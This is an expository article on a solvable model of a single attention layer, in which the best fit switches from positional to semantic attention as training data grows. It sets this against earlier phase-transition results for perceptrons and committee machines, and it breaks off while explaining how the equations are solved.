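# Positional and semantic attention in a solvable model: a phase transition in the amount of training data

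## Attention by position, attention by content, and sharp changes in learning before 2024

Attention is the operation that lets the parts of an input influence one another in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words in a text, small square patches in an image) and represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers. An attention layer then replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. The weights can depend on the tokens' positions, their content, or both. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed an attention layer simple enough to solve. They found that its best fit to the training data switches abruptly from attending by position to attending by content as the number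 of examples grows. Their work combines earlier research on the theory of attention layers with the statistical physics of how simple neural networks learn from examples, a field in which researchers had been finding such abrupt changes since about 1990.

### Tokens, weights and positions

For a sequence of L tokens, an attention layer first computes a score for every pair. In the standard design it multiplies each token's vector by two trained matrices, which gives the token a query and a key. The score of token i for token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, usually divided by the square root of d. A function called softmax then turns each row of scores into weights: it exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of the row, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The resulting L by L table is the attention matrix. Its row i holds the weights with which token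 i averages over all tokens. (A third trained matrix produces the values, the vectors that enter the average. Simplified models often drop it and average the tokens themselves.)

This computation does not depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffling them shuffles the outputs in the same way, so the layer treats a sentence as a bag of words. Transformers therefore add to each token a positional encoding p, a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence and is the same for every input. Each score then depends on both content and position, and training determines how much it depends on each.

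Semantic attention computes its weights only from the content of the tokens. Suppose a layer uses a single weight vector Q for both queries and keys. It takes the dot product of Q with each token, and the score of a pair of tokens is the product of their dot products. If Q picks out the first coordinate and the tokens are (1, 3) and (2, −1), the dot products are 1 and 2. The first token's scores are then 1 and 2, which softmax turns into the weights 0.27 and 0.73. The second token's scores are 2 and 4, which give the weights 0.12 and 0.88. The first token's output is 0.27 times (1, 3) plus 0.73 times (2, −1), or about (1.73, 0.08).

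Positional attention uses the same attention matrix for every input. If the matrix has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), each token puts 60% of its weight on itself and 40% on its neighbour, and the first output for the tokens above is (1.4, 1.4).

| Numbers that Q reads from tokens 1 and 2 | Positional attention matrix | Semantic attention matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) | (0.27, 0.73), (0.12, 0.88) |
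| 2 and 1 (the same tokens, swapped) | (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) | (0.88, 0.12), (0.73, 0.27) |
| 1 and −1 (a new second token) | (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) | (0.88, 0.12), (0.12, 0.88) |

The same softmax layer can attend by position or by content, and the direction of Q, which is set in training, determines which it does. Suppose the encodings of the two positions are opposite vectors, and Q maps the first to +0.45, the second to −0.45, and the tokens' content to almost zero. The first row of scores is then about +0.2 and −0.2, and the second row is the reverse. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the first row, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, so the layer attends by position.

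### A target, a student and an infinite limit

Physicists who study learning usually begin with a known rule, called the target or teacher, whose weights they draw at random. They generate random inputs, compute the target's outputs, and fit a second network, the student, to these examples. The weights are hidden from the student, but the researchers know them and can measure exactly how close the student has come to the target, which nobody can do with real text. However, the data are random numbers, with none of the structure of language.

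Let n be the number of training examples and d the dimension of the input (for attention, the dimension of a token). The analysis then takes the proportional limit, in which n and d both grow without bound while their ratio α = n/d, called the sample complexity, stays fixed. This limit is natural for a student with about d weights, since far fewer than d examples would leave most of the weights undetermined. It also greatly simplifies the analysis.

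The perceptron, the simplest neural network, outputs the sign of the dot product between its weights and the input. For a random Gaussian input, the probability that the student and the target disagree is the angle between their weight vectors divided by π. The student's error therefore depends only on the overlap, the normalised dot product of the two weight vectors, even if the student has a million weights. The error is one half at an overlap of 0, about 25% at 0.7, and zero at 1. Because the overlap is an average over d coordinates, it varies less from one training set to the next as d grows. Order parameters are quantities like this, which are few in number and stop being random in the limit of large d. Once they satisfy a closed set of equations, a problem with d unknowns reduces to one with only a few. For decades researchers derived such equations mostly with the replica method, a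 powerful but not rigorous calculation from the physics of disordered magnets. Mathematicians later proved many of its results.

The limit of infinite d also makes a change truly sharp. In a finite system, two solutions may fit the data almost equally well, and which one fits better depends partly on which examples happen to be drawn. Near the crossing point, some training sets favour one solution and some the other, so the average over training sets changes smoothly. As d grows, these random differences average out and the transition window narrows, closing to a point only at infinite d. Cui and colleagues compare this with the Ising model of a magnet, where theorists had to let the number of particles go to infinity before they could prove that magnetisation sets in at a definite temperature. They add that predictions from the infinite limit usually match simulations closely even at moderate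 sizes, which makes them relevant to finite networks.

Physicists distinguish two kinds of phase transition, and both can be illustrated with a toy loss that has one order parameter, z. Let r be a number that falls as the amount of data grows.

- With the loss r·z² + z⁴, the lowest point is at z = 0 as long as r is positive. Once r is negative it moves away from zero, to z² = −r/2. The order parameter leaves zero without a jump. This is a continuous transition.
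- With the loss r·z² − 2z⁴ + z⁶, the only minimum at large r is z = 0. When r falls to 4/3, a second minimum appears near z = 0.82, higher than the first. At r = 1 the two are level, and below that the second is lower, so the global minimum jumps from z = 0 to z = 1. This is a first-order transition: two minima exchange rank and the order parameter jumps.

In the first-order case, the old minimum at z = 0 remains a local minimum until r reaches zero, even after it is no longer the lowest. An algorithm that starts there and only moves downhill will stay there, although a better solution exists. Physicists call such a leftover minimum metastable, and they call the point at which a second minimum first appears the spinodal. An algorithm can therefore miss the best solution over a range of data sizes.

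### The jump in the binary perceptron

The clearest early example of a sharp change in learning is a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Györgyi (1990) and Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that its error can drop discontinuously to zero as the number of examples grows. Sompolinsky and colleagues contrasted this with networks whose weights vary continuously and whose training error is a smooth function of the weights. The error of these networks falls gradually, eventually as one over the number of examples.

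Counting the possible weight vectors explains the jump. There are 2^d of them, and about 2^(0.61d) have an overlap of 0.7 with the target. Each of these agrees with the target on a random example with probability 0.747, so it fits all αd examples with probability of about 2^(−0.42αd). On average, none fits them all once α exceeds 0.61/0.42, or about 1.45. Vectors that differ from the target in only one weight out of a hundred still misclassify about 6% of inputs, and there are so few of them that, by the same calculation, all are eliminated by α of about 0.85. The last wrong candidates are therefore quite far from the target, and when they are eliminated the error falls straight from a sizeable value to zero.

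Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that with α = 2.0821 there is almost surely no wrong perceptron left that fits all the examples. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, lowered this value to about 1.448, the point where the average count above stops growing. This value is too high because a few unusual training sets leave many wrong perceptrons that fit, which inflates the average. The replica method calculates the typical case instead and puts the transition at about 1.249. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the replica formula behind this value is correct for the perceptron and a broad family of related models.

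They also studied what an efficient algorithm can do, using an iterative method called approximate message passing. A simple recursion on the overlap predicts the method's progress in the infinite limit. On the binary perceptron, it reaches perfect generalisation only when α exceeds about 1.493. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the examples determine the target, but the algorithm fails to find it. In 2017 Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient method that did better in such a region, and they tended to conjecture that none exists. With a different distribution of weights, where some are zero and the rest Gaussian, they found no transition. The error decreases smoothly, and message passing is optimal throughout.

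### Specialisation in the committee machine

The jump can also occur without discrete weights, as the committee machine shows. This network has one hidden layer of K perceptrons, called hidden units, and its output is their majority vote. A transition can change what the network computes as well as how well it does so, which makes the committee machine the closest precedent for the result on attention.

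When both target and student are committee machines, the student can fit the data in two ways. In the unspecialised solution, each of its hidden units overlaps equally with every hidden unit of the target, while in the specialised solution each aligns with one particular target unit. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) worked out which solution is optimal. With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, the optimal solution changes continuously from unspecialised to specialised at about 2.04 examples per input dimension. The two hidden units learn the same thing up to that point, then start to differ as the amount of data grows, and the error falls quickly.

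With many hidden units the transition becomes first-order. Aubin and colleagues rescaled the amount of data by dividing it by the input dimension and the number of hidden units. The specialised solution first appears as a local optimum when this rescaled amount reaches about 7.17, and it becomes the global optimum at about 7.65. The best achievable error stays at about 0.28 until 7.65, where it drops discontinuously, and then shrinks roughly as 1.25 divided by the rescaled amount of data. The weights are continuous, so discrete weights cannot explain this jump as they did in the binary perceptron. A nonlinearity is essential, because Aubin and colleagues found no specialisation in networks with linear units. Their proof of the underlying formula relies on a technical assumption they did not prove.

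When all the hidden units of a committee machine have the same weights, the two-layer network acts like a single perceptron, which is a linear rule. This unspecialised solution is therefore simpler than one in which the units differ. The units can be told apart only when the amount of training data exceeds a specialisation threshold. Cui and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that linear regression already matches the best possible test accuracy below this threshold, while a strictly better accuracy is possible above it.

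In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (1993), Schwarze and Hertz calculated a free energy, a function of the order parameters that balances the quality of a fit against the number of weight settings that achieve it. As the training set grows, a second minimum with specialised units appears in this function and later becomes the lowest. The unspecialised minimum stays metastable however large the training set, and the time a random search needs to escape from it grows exponentially with the size of the network.

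In their simulations of committees with binary weights and 99 inputs, training at low noise missed the predicted transition and stayed trapped in the poor state. It followed the theory only at higher noise. They also simulated a setup closer to ordinary practice, a smoothed committee with 45 inputs and 3 hidden units trained by backpropagation. The error averaged over 50 runs first levelled off and then fell fairly smoothly to zero. The decrease looked smooth because the average combined runs that had stayed in the unspecialised solution with runs that had found the specialised one. Averaged learning curves can therefore hide a threshold.

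Message passing does no better on large committees. According to Aubin and colleagues, it stays on the plateau even after the specialised solution has become optimal, unless the number of examples per input dimension grows at least as fast as the square of the number of hidden units. The gap between what can be learned from the data and what the algorithm finds is very wide here, though it is modest in the binary perceptron.

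However, none of these studies quite matches how people train networks, which is by minimising a loss and keeping one set of weights. Barbier, Aubin and their colleagues analysed an optimal student that is given the distribution of the target's weights and averages over every weight setting compatible with the examples. Schwarze and Hertz studied a random search at a fixed noise level. The picture of two minima that exchange rank carries over to practical training, but there is no reason to expect the same critical values.

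### Theories of attention before 2024

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, asked why transformers trained on images learn that neighbouring patches belong together, although nothing in their design favours neighbours. Standard attention was too hard to analyse directly, so they studied a simpler layer, which they called positional attention. Its scores depend only on the positional encodings, and the tokens enter only through the values. To simplify further, they trained the table of scores itself, together with a single value vector.

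Jelassi and colleagues used artificial images whose patches fall into fixed groups; in one illustration, a grid of sixteen patches is split into four square blocks. In each image, every patch in one randomly chosen group carries a feature whose sign is the label. The same feature also appears with random signs on scattered patches in the other groups, often enough to outweigh the signal in a simple sum. They proved that any rule that applies a function to one weighted sum of the patches gets at least one image in eight wrong. A layer that averages within groups can do much better, because the signs all agree only in the signal group.

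They then proved that gradient descent finds this solution in three stages. First, the value vector aligns with the feature while the attention weights hardly move, which leaves the model no better than a linear rule. Next, the scores between patches of the same group grow much faster than the scores between groups. Finally, once the groups are learned, the value vector grows again and the error vanishes. They also showed that a one-layer transformer can classify these images correctly with encodings that do not reflect the groups, so gradient descent was not bound to learn them. On a different artificial task, with purely Gaussian patches, a trained transformer did reach a low test error without learning the spatial structure, so what gradient descent learns evidently depends on the data.

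Positional attention also performed well in practice. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, a small vision transformer whose attention weights depended only on position, not content, classified 68.9% of test images correctly, against 71.9% for the same network with ordinary attention. The three-point loss is real but small, so much of what attention does seems to be positional, at least for images.

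The theorem for finite training sets shows that learning succeeds when the number of examples is some polynomial in the dimension. This bound is far too loose to determine the amount of data at which learning starts to succeed.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) obtained an exact answer for a closely related layer in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*. They studied masked language modelling, the task of predicting a hidden word from the rest of the sentence, and generated their sentences from a Potts model. In this model from physics, each site in a sequence takes one of C colours, which here stand for words. A matrix J sets how strongly each pair of sites interacts, and a matrix U sets how similar the colours are. The probability of a colour at the hidden site is proportional to the exponential of a sum over all other sites, each weighted by its entry in J.

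Factored attention, in which the weights depend only on positions and the values only on content, has the same mathematical form. Its attention matrix corresponds to J (up to a constant) and its value matrix to U. In an experiment with 3,000 sequences of 20 sites and 20 colours, a single factored layer reached the best possible test loss and recovered the interactions. A single layer of ordinary attention did not, though three ordinary layers did better than one. Making the factored layer's weights depend partly on content worsened its results, so being able to attend by content is a disadvantage on such data, where the true interactions depend on position.

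To calculate how many samples the layer needs, Rende and colleagues simplified the model further by replacing the colours with Gaussian variables, hiding the same site in every sequence, and training with a squared error. In the limit of long sequences, with the number of samples proportional to their length, a few overlaps determine the test loss exactly. The loss rises at first as data are added, peaks when there are as many samples as sites, and then falls steadily. The peak marks the largest training set that the layer can fit perfectly, noise included. Because this learning problem is convex, its loss has a single minimum, so the peak cannot mark a change of mechanism in which one solution overtakes another.

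Empirical work on language models had reported mechanisms that emerged during learning and brought qualitatively new abilities, but nobody knew whether such an emergence was a fast but smooth improvement or a sharp transition. The committee machine shows that theory alone cannot decide this in advance, since the same kind of specialisation is continuous with two hidden units and abrupt with many. The question could hardly be studied for attention, because the layers that Jelassi, Rende and their colleagues could analyse attend only by position and have no second mechanism to switch to. Answering it required a layer that could attend by either position or content and was still simple enough to solve in the proportional limit.

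## The 2024 model and the counting task behind it

Cui and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in February 2024. It opened with an experiment in which a small transformer learns to count, which it can do equally well by attending to positions or to content. In the final version, which they presented as a spotlight at NeurIPS in December 2024, the experiment is in an appendix and the main text starts with a simpler model that they could solve. The paper also appeared in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in July 2025. The experiment is still the easiest introduction to the model because it shows both mechanisms in a network that does a recognisable task.

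### Two ways to count

In the counting task, also called the histogram task, the network has to output, for each letter in a sequence, how often that letter occurs in the whole sequence. For A, B, B, C, A, B the correct output is 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. Cui and colleagues drew sequences of 15 letters at random from an alphabet of 15, and used 35,000 for training and 15,000 for testing.

The transformer represents each letter in the sequence as the sum of two trained vectors, one for the letter and one for its position. A single attention layer, with separate query, key and value matrices, mixes these sums. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer then turns each mixed vector into a count.

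To control what attention could use, Cui and colleagues split the d coordinates into two halves, with the letter vectors nonzero only in the first half and the position vectors only in the second. For the positional version, they set the query and key weights that read the letter half to zero and froze them there throughout training, so the scores could depend only on positions. For the semantic version, they did the same to the weights that read the position half. (The formulas in the appendix swap the two blocks of weights, apparently by mistake, since the text and the resulting attention matrices both fit the description here.) The value matrix stayed free in both versions, so the letters always entered the average, and the freezing restricted only how that average was weighted.

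Both versions count almost perfectly, with about 99.9% test accuracy, but their attention matrices look quite different. In the examples Cui and colleagues print for ten-letter sequences, every letter in the positional version puts about 0.42 of its attention weight on itself and 0.06 or 0.07 on each of the others, whatever the letters are. The attention layer roughly sums the whole sequence, and the feed-forward network does the counting. The extra weight on the letter itself presumably marks which letter to count.

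In the semantic version, a letter gives each copy of itself about five times as much weight as it gives any other letter. In the sequence BBCCDDBBBB, each B puts 0.15 on every B and 0.03 on each other letter, so about 90% of its weight goes to B's. Each C puts 0.28 on each of the two C's, or 56% in total. A letter that occurs only once puts about a third of its weight on itself. The share of weight on a letter's own copies rises with the count, so the feed-forward network can compute the count from that share.

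A later study of the same task makes it doubtful that attention does the counting in the semantic version. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) left out the positional encodings and distinguished two strategies. In relation-based counting, attention compares pairs of tokens, and the feed-forward network needs only one hidden unit to read off the result. In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward network has a hidden unit for every letter of the alphabet and checks the mixed vector against each letter. This strategy works even if the attention matrix is the same for every input.

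Behrens and colleagues found that ordinary softmax attention also had to count by inventory, although its weights were clearly semantic. Because each row of weights sums to one, averaging leaves a feature that all tokens share unchanged, however many copies of a letter there are, so that feature cannot serve as a counter. With an alphabet of 32 letters, these models came close to 100% accuracy only when both the dimension of the vectors and the number of hidden units exceeded 32. Adding a special token at the start of every sequence solved this problem, because the weight on this token can vary with the count. The counting transformer of Cui and colleagues uses softmax and has no such token, so its feed-forward network probably does much of the counting in both versions.

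These solutions might have existed only because some weights were frozen, in which case the weights would drift away from them once unfrozen. To test this, Cui and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the trained weights, unfroze the rest, and trained for another 100 epochs (passes through the training set). They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small random batches of examples. The loss fell a little further and the accuracy rose slightly, but the attention matrices kept their form. The table gives averages over ten runs.

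| | Positional version | Semantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy before the weights were released | 99.885% (± 0.04) | 99.895% (± 0.12) |
| Distance the weights moved in the original training | 158.85 (± 4.35) | 163.69 (± 8.88) |
| Distance they moved in the 100 further epochs | 0.61 (± 0.13) | 0.46 (± 0.24) |

The weights moved less than half a percent as far as they had in the original training, so Cui and colleagues call both solutions local minima. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the loss was still falling. The scores also depend on products of query and key weights. Where both are close to zero, the gradient that would make them grow is close to zero too, so the weights could take more than 100 epochs to escape.

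The experiment does not show when a network would learn one solution rather than the other. Both solve the task, each emerged only with its own set of frozen weights, and the amount of data was always the same. Cui and colleagues note that the result is an interpretation of an experiment and does not precisely describe the conditions under which each mechanism arises. To describe those conditions precisely, they needed a task on which the two mechanisms compete.

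### Random tokens and a mixed target

The solvable model keeps the attention layer and drops the alphabet, the classification into counts and the feed-forward network. Its input x is a table with L rows, one for each token, and d columns. In the standard setting, every entry is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² = 0.25. Cui and colleagues chose independent tokens to keep the formulas manageable. The tokens still interact in the task because the target mixes them.

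The target has two parts:

y = [(1 − ω) softmax(x Q* Q*ᵀ xᵀ / d) + ω A] x

The expression in square brackets is the target's attention matrix, and multiplying it by x averages the tokens, with the matrix's entries as weights. Q* is a vector of d hidden weights, which Cui and colleagues draw once from a standard Gaussian distribution. Its dot product with each token, divided by √d, is typically about 0.5 in size. A is a fixed L by L matrix that does not depend on the tokens.

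The positionality ω sets the balance between the two parts. At ω = 0 the target is purely semantic, and at ω = 1 it is purely positional, with A as its attention matrix. In between, its attention matrix is a weighted average of the two. Suppose that A has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and that Q* reads 0.5 from the first token and 1 from the second. The scores, which are products of these numbers, are then 0.25 and 0.5 in the first row, and 0.5 and 1 in the second. They lead to these weights:

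| Positionality ω | Weights of token 1 | Weights of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.44, 0.56) | (0.38, 0.62) |
| 0.3 | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.38, 0.62) |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) |

Even the purely semantic target has a regularity that a positional student can use. A token's score with itself is a square, so it is never negative, while the score between two different tokens is equally likely to be negative or positive. Averaged over random sequences of two tokens, each token puts about 0.56 of its attention weight on itself. A positional student can learn this average but not the variation between sequences.

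### The student and its loss

The student is an attention layer with a trainable weight vector Q:

f(x) = softmax((x + p) Q Qᵀ (x + p)ᵀ / d) (x + p)

The trained model has no counterpart to the matrix A, so it can attend by position only through the positional encodings p, a fixed table with one row for each position. Positional and semantic attention therefore both depend on the same d entries of Q, which can align with the hidden weights Q* or with p.

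This attention layer is simpler than a real transformer's in several ways. It uses the same weights for queries and keys. Cui and colleagues could also solve the version with separate weights, but sharing them gives simpler formulas that are easier to interpret. The query weights form a single vector, instead of the large matrix in a standard layer. Their method works for any small number of such vectors that stays fixed as d grows, a restriction they acknowledge is mainly technical. They point out that practitioners also use such low-rank weights to compress or fine-tune language models.

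The value matrix is the identity, so the student averages the tokens themselves, as the target does. It learns only the attention matrix. Cui and colleagues expect their method could handle a trained value matrix of low rank, but the student's outputs would then have fewer than d coordinates and could no longer be compared with this target. The attention layer has only one head, and nothing follows the layer.

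Training looks for the weights Q that minimise the regularised squared error over the n training sequences x₁ to xₙ:

Σᵢ ‖y(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)‖² / (2d) + (λ/2) ‖Q‖²

The bars denote length, so the first term sums the squared differences between the correct outputs and the student's. The second term is a ridge penalty of strength λ, which discourages large weights. Both terms grow in proportion to d when n does, so neither becomes negligible in the proportional limit. The test error is the expected squared difference on a fresh sequence, divided by dL. Since Q enters the student only through the product Q Qᵀ, the weights Q and −Q give the same outputs, and every minimum of the loss at Q has a matching one at −Q.

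In high dimensions, this loss measures how much the two attention matrices differ. Two independent random tokens are almost orthogonal when d is large, because each has a squared length of about 0.25d while their dot product is only of order √d. The squared difference between the outputs, divided by d, is then 0.25 times the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two attention matrices. Suppose the target has the weights in the middle row of the table above and the student attends with the matrix A. The student's weights are off by 0.11 in each entry of the first row and by less than 0.02 in each entry of the second, which gives an error of about 0.0033. Errors in this model are usually a few thousandths for this reason, so a difference of 0.001 between two solutions is substantial.

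Near-orthogonality also means that a training example reveals the target's attention matrix for that sequence almost completely, because the dot product of an output with each token recovers the weight on that token. The correct outputs contain no noise. The student has to learn the rule that produces the matrices. At ω = 0 it can represent this rule exactly by setting Q equal to Q*. For any larger ω in the standard setting, no choice of Q reproduces the target, so the student can only approximate it. This makes the two mechanisms compete, which they did not do in the counting task.

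### The standard setting and the length of p

Most of Cui and colleagues' results concern sequences of two tokens, the shortest length at which attention weights can vary. A single number then determines each row of the attention matrix, since its two entries sum to one.

| Quantity | Standard setting |
|---|---|
| Sequence length L | 2 |
| Weights of target and student | One vector each (rank one) |
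| Positional matrix A | Rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) |
| Variance of each token entry, σ² | 0.25 |
| Positional encodings | Opposite vectors, p₁ = −p₂, with all entries of p₁ equal |
| Hidden weights Q* | Standard Gaussian entries |
| Positionality ω | 0.3 in the main example, varied for the phase diagram |
| Ridge penalty λ | 0.001 |

The paper is inconsistent about the length of the positional encodings. Its analysis assumes that this length stays fixed as d grows, but it gives p₁ as the all-ones vector, which has length √d. For a student whose weights Q are also all 1, which is an ordinary size, the dot product of Q with this p₁ is d, so the positional part of a token's score with itself is d²/d = d. At d = 1,000, softmax would put practically all the weight on the token itself. If p₁ has length one instead, the dot product is √d and the score is 1, which gives moderate weights. A fixed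 length is therefore the sensible reading. The simplest choice is length one, which makes every entry of p₁ equal to 1/√d.

When p has a fixed length, including it outside the softmax also makes no difference in the limit. In the poster *A phase transition between positional & semantic learning in a solvable model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024), the student adds p only to compute the scores, then averages the tokens without it. A token has a length of about 0.5√d, or 16 at d = 1,000, so adding a vector of length one hardly changes the average. But p still has its full effect on the scores, because Q can point in its direction.

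Two overlaps describe where the trained weights Q̂ point. The positional overlap is m = Q̂ᵀp₁/√d. The paper's main definition divides by d, but its derivations divide by √d, which fits encodings of fixed length. The student gets m from the first position's encoding and −m from the second's, since the two encodings are opposite. The semantic overlap is θ = Q̂ᵀΣQ*/d, where Σ is the covariance matrix of a token. In the standard setting Σ is 0.25 times the identity matrix, so θ is about 0.25 when Q̂ equals Q* and about zero when the two are unrelated. A student with the weights Q* has almost no positional overlap because p₁ is unrelated to Q*, which makes m typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 at d = 1,000.

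### What a student aligned with p computes

Consider a student whose weights point exactly along the first positional encoding, Q = a√d p₁, so that its positional overlap m equals a. If the tokens' content is ignored, the scores are a² on the diagonal and −a² off it, and softmax gives each token a weight on itself of

1 / (1 + exp(−2a²))

This weight equals the 0.6 in the matrix A when 2a² = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so a ≈ 0.45, as in the earlier example with two opposite encodings. Since 2a² cannot be negative, a student of this kind always puts at least half of the weight on the token itself, which suits this particular A.

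However, the student reads its numbers from the sum of token and encoding, and the tokens are random in every direction, including the direction of p₁. With a = 0.45, each token adds a random number to what the student reads from the position, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.22. If the first token adds 0.22 and the second adds nothing, the student reads 0.67 and −0.45. Its weights become (0.68, 0.32) and (0.38, 0.62), although the positions have not changed.

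Rescaling Q does not help, because it multiplies the positional signal and the noise by the same factor, leaving the noise half as large as the signal. Turning Q away from p₁ makes the ratio worse, because the signal shrinks while the noise stays the same for weights of a given length. Cui and colleagues therefore describe such a student's mechanism as only partly positional. Even when the target is purely positional, this student can match A only approximately.

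## How the model is solved

The student has d weights, and its training loss depends on all of them and on every entry of the n training sequences. In the proportional limit, Cui and colleagues replace this problem with a closed set of equations for a few averages. Their Result 4.2 gives these equations for any fixed sequence length and number of weight vectors, along with formulas for the training loss and test error at each solution. Parts of the derivation rest on assumptions that nobody has proved for this model, so the result is not a theorem. With two tokens and one weight vector, the equations are short enough to write out in full.

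### From d weights to one number per token

Random tokens are almost orthogonal in high dimensions, so the derivation replaces x xᵀ/d, the matrix of the tokens' dot products divided by d, with its limit, a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all 0.25 in the standard setting. The loss then depends only on the difference between the two attention matrices. At d = 1,000, the diagonal entries of x xᵀ/d still vary by about 0.011 from one sequence to the next, and the off-diagonal entries by about 0.008.

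This replacement introduces negligible error for all weights Q at once. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so the error for one sequence is of order 1/√d whatever Q is. Over n sequences these errors add up to order √d at most, while the total loss is of order d.

The attention matrices in turn depend on the tokens through very few numbers. Let c₁ and c₂ be the student's readings of the two tokens, and u₁ and u₂ the target's:

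c₁ = (x₁ + p₁)·Q̂/√d and u₁ = x₁·Q*/√d, and likewise for the second token.

On a sequence not used in training, each reading is a fixed weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian. The student's readings have means m and −m and variance q = Q̂ᵀΣQ̂/d. The target's readings have mean zero and variance 0.25. The student's and target's readings of the same token have covariance θ, and readings of different tokens are independent.

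With two tokens, it is enough to follow the weight that each token puts on itself. Write s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The student's weights are then

a₁ = s(c₁(c₁ − c₂)) and a₂ = s(c₂(c₂ − c₁)),

and the target's are

b₁ = (1 − ω) s(u₁(u₁ − u₂)) + 0.6ω and b₂ = (1 − ω) s(u₂(u₂ − u₁)) + 0.6ω.

The test error follows directly:

test error = 0.25 · E[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²]

Here E is the average over the four Gaussian readings. It is easy to compute numerically because d no longer appears. For example, if the target is purely semantic, the error is zero when m = 0 and q = θ = 0.25, because each of the student's readings then equals the target's. For longer sequences, the general formula sums the squared differences between all corresponding entries of the two matrices, weighted by the token variances, and divides by L.

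So the test error requires only q, m and θ. What remains is to find their values for the trained weights.

### How one training example moves the student

The readings follow a different distribution on the training sequences, because training adjusted Q̂ to fit them. To handle this, the analysis starts with a student trained on all the examples except one. The missing sequence had no effect on this student's weights, so its readings c₁ and c₂ of that sequence are Gaussian, as above. When the student is retrained with the missing example included, the weights shift slightly and the readings move from c₁ and c₂ to new values z₁ and z₂, which fit the example better.

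The new readings are the values that minimise

(z₁ − c₁)²/(2V) + (z₂ − c₂)²/(2V) + ℓ(z₁, z₂),

where ℓ is the loss on this example, 0.25 · [(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²], with the student's weights computed from z₁ and z₂. Mathematicians call this small minimisation a proximal step. The first two terms are the cost of moving the readings, since any change in Q̂ worsens the fit to the other examples or increases the ridge penalty. The number V measures how easily the readings move. It has no cross term between the tokens because they are nearly orthogonal, so the weights can adjust to one without disturbing the other.

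Suppose the student's readings of two tokens are 0.5 and −0.5. Each token then has a weight of 0.62 on itself, compared with 0.70 in the target. With V = 20, the best new readings are about 0.61 and −0.61, which raise the weights to 0.68 and reduce the loss on the example from 0.0030 to 0.0002. With V = 2, the best new readings are only about 0.53 and −0.53, which raise the weights to 0.64.

With two tokens, the test error is the average of ℓ(c₁, c₂), and the average error on a training example is the average of ℓ(z₁, z₂). Because both use the same function ℓ, the gap between them comes entirely from the proximal step.

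### The equations

Define the pull of an example on a reading as f = (z − c)/V. It is positive if the example raises the reading and negative if it lowers it. Four averages over the training examples summarise the pulls:

- m̂ = α E[f₁ − f₂]
- θ̂ = α E[∂f₁/∂u₁ + ∂f₂/∂u₂]
- q̂ = α E[f₁² + f₂²]
- V̂ = −α E[∂f₁/∂c₁ + ∂f₂/∂c₂]

With D = λ + V̂/4, these averages determine the quantities that describe the student:

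- m = m̂/D
- θ = θ̂/(16D)
- q = (m̂² + θ̂²/16 + q̂/4)/(4D²)
- V = 1/(4D)

This is Result 4.2 in the standard setting, with positional encodings of length one and the contributions of the two tokens added. The general version has a separate set of quantities for each token. It also averages over the coordinates, because the variances of the tokens, the encodings and the hidden weights may differ between coordinates. Cui and colleagues write θ̂ and V̂ without derivatives, which is equivalent for Gaussian readings and more convenient to compute.

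| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | Positional overlap: the part of the reading that comes from the token's position |
| θ | Semantic overlap: how closely the student's reading follows the target's |
| q | Variance of the student's readings over random tokens |
| V | How far a reading moves in response to a pull of size one |
| m̂ | Average pull towards the positional encoding |
| θ̂ | How strongly the pulls respond to the target's readings, and so the pull towards Q* |
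| q̂ | Total squared pull, which becomes noise in the weights |
| V̂ | How strongly the examples resist a change in the readings |

The hatted quantities become easier to interpret once one looks at the trained weights themselves. According to the derivation, in the limit these weights behave like

Q̂ = [m̂ √d p₁ + (θ̂/4) Q* + (√q̂/2) g]/D,

where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The trained weights are thus a multiple of the positional encoding, a multiple of the hidden weights, and noise from the particular training set. The equations for m, θ and q follow by taking the dot products of this sum with p₁, Q* and itself. The coefficients of p₁ and Q* contain a factor α, while the coefficient of the noise contains only √α. If the pulls stayed the same, more data would therefore make the weights less noisy.

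The training loss, divided by d, is

α E[ℓ(z₁, z₂)] + 2λq,

in which the second term is the ridge penalty. Cui and colleagues leave out the part of the loss that depends only on the target. This shifts the values for all solutions by the same amount, so it does not affect which one is lowest. (The proximal objective in the paper's main text also lacks an overall factor of one half. The factor does not change the best readings, but the training loss needs it, and the appendix has it.)

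### Why different starts lead to different solutions

To solve the equations, one guesses values for m, θ, q and V, computes the hatted averages from them, uses these averages to compute new values, and repeats until the values stop changing. The result can depend on the initial guess because of two symmetries.

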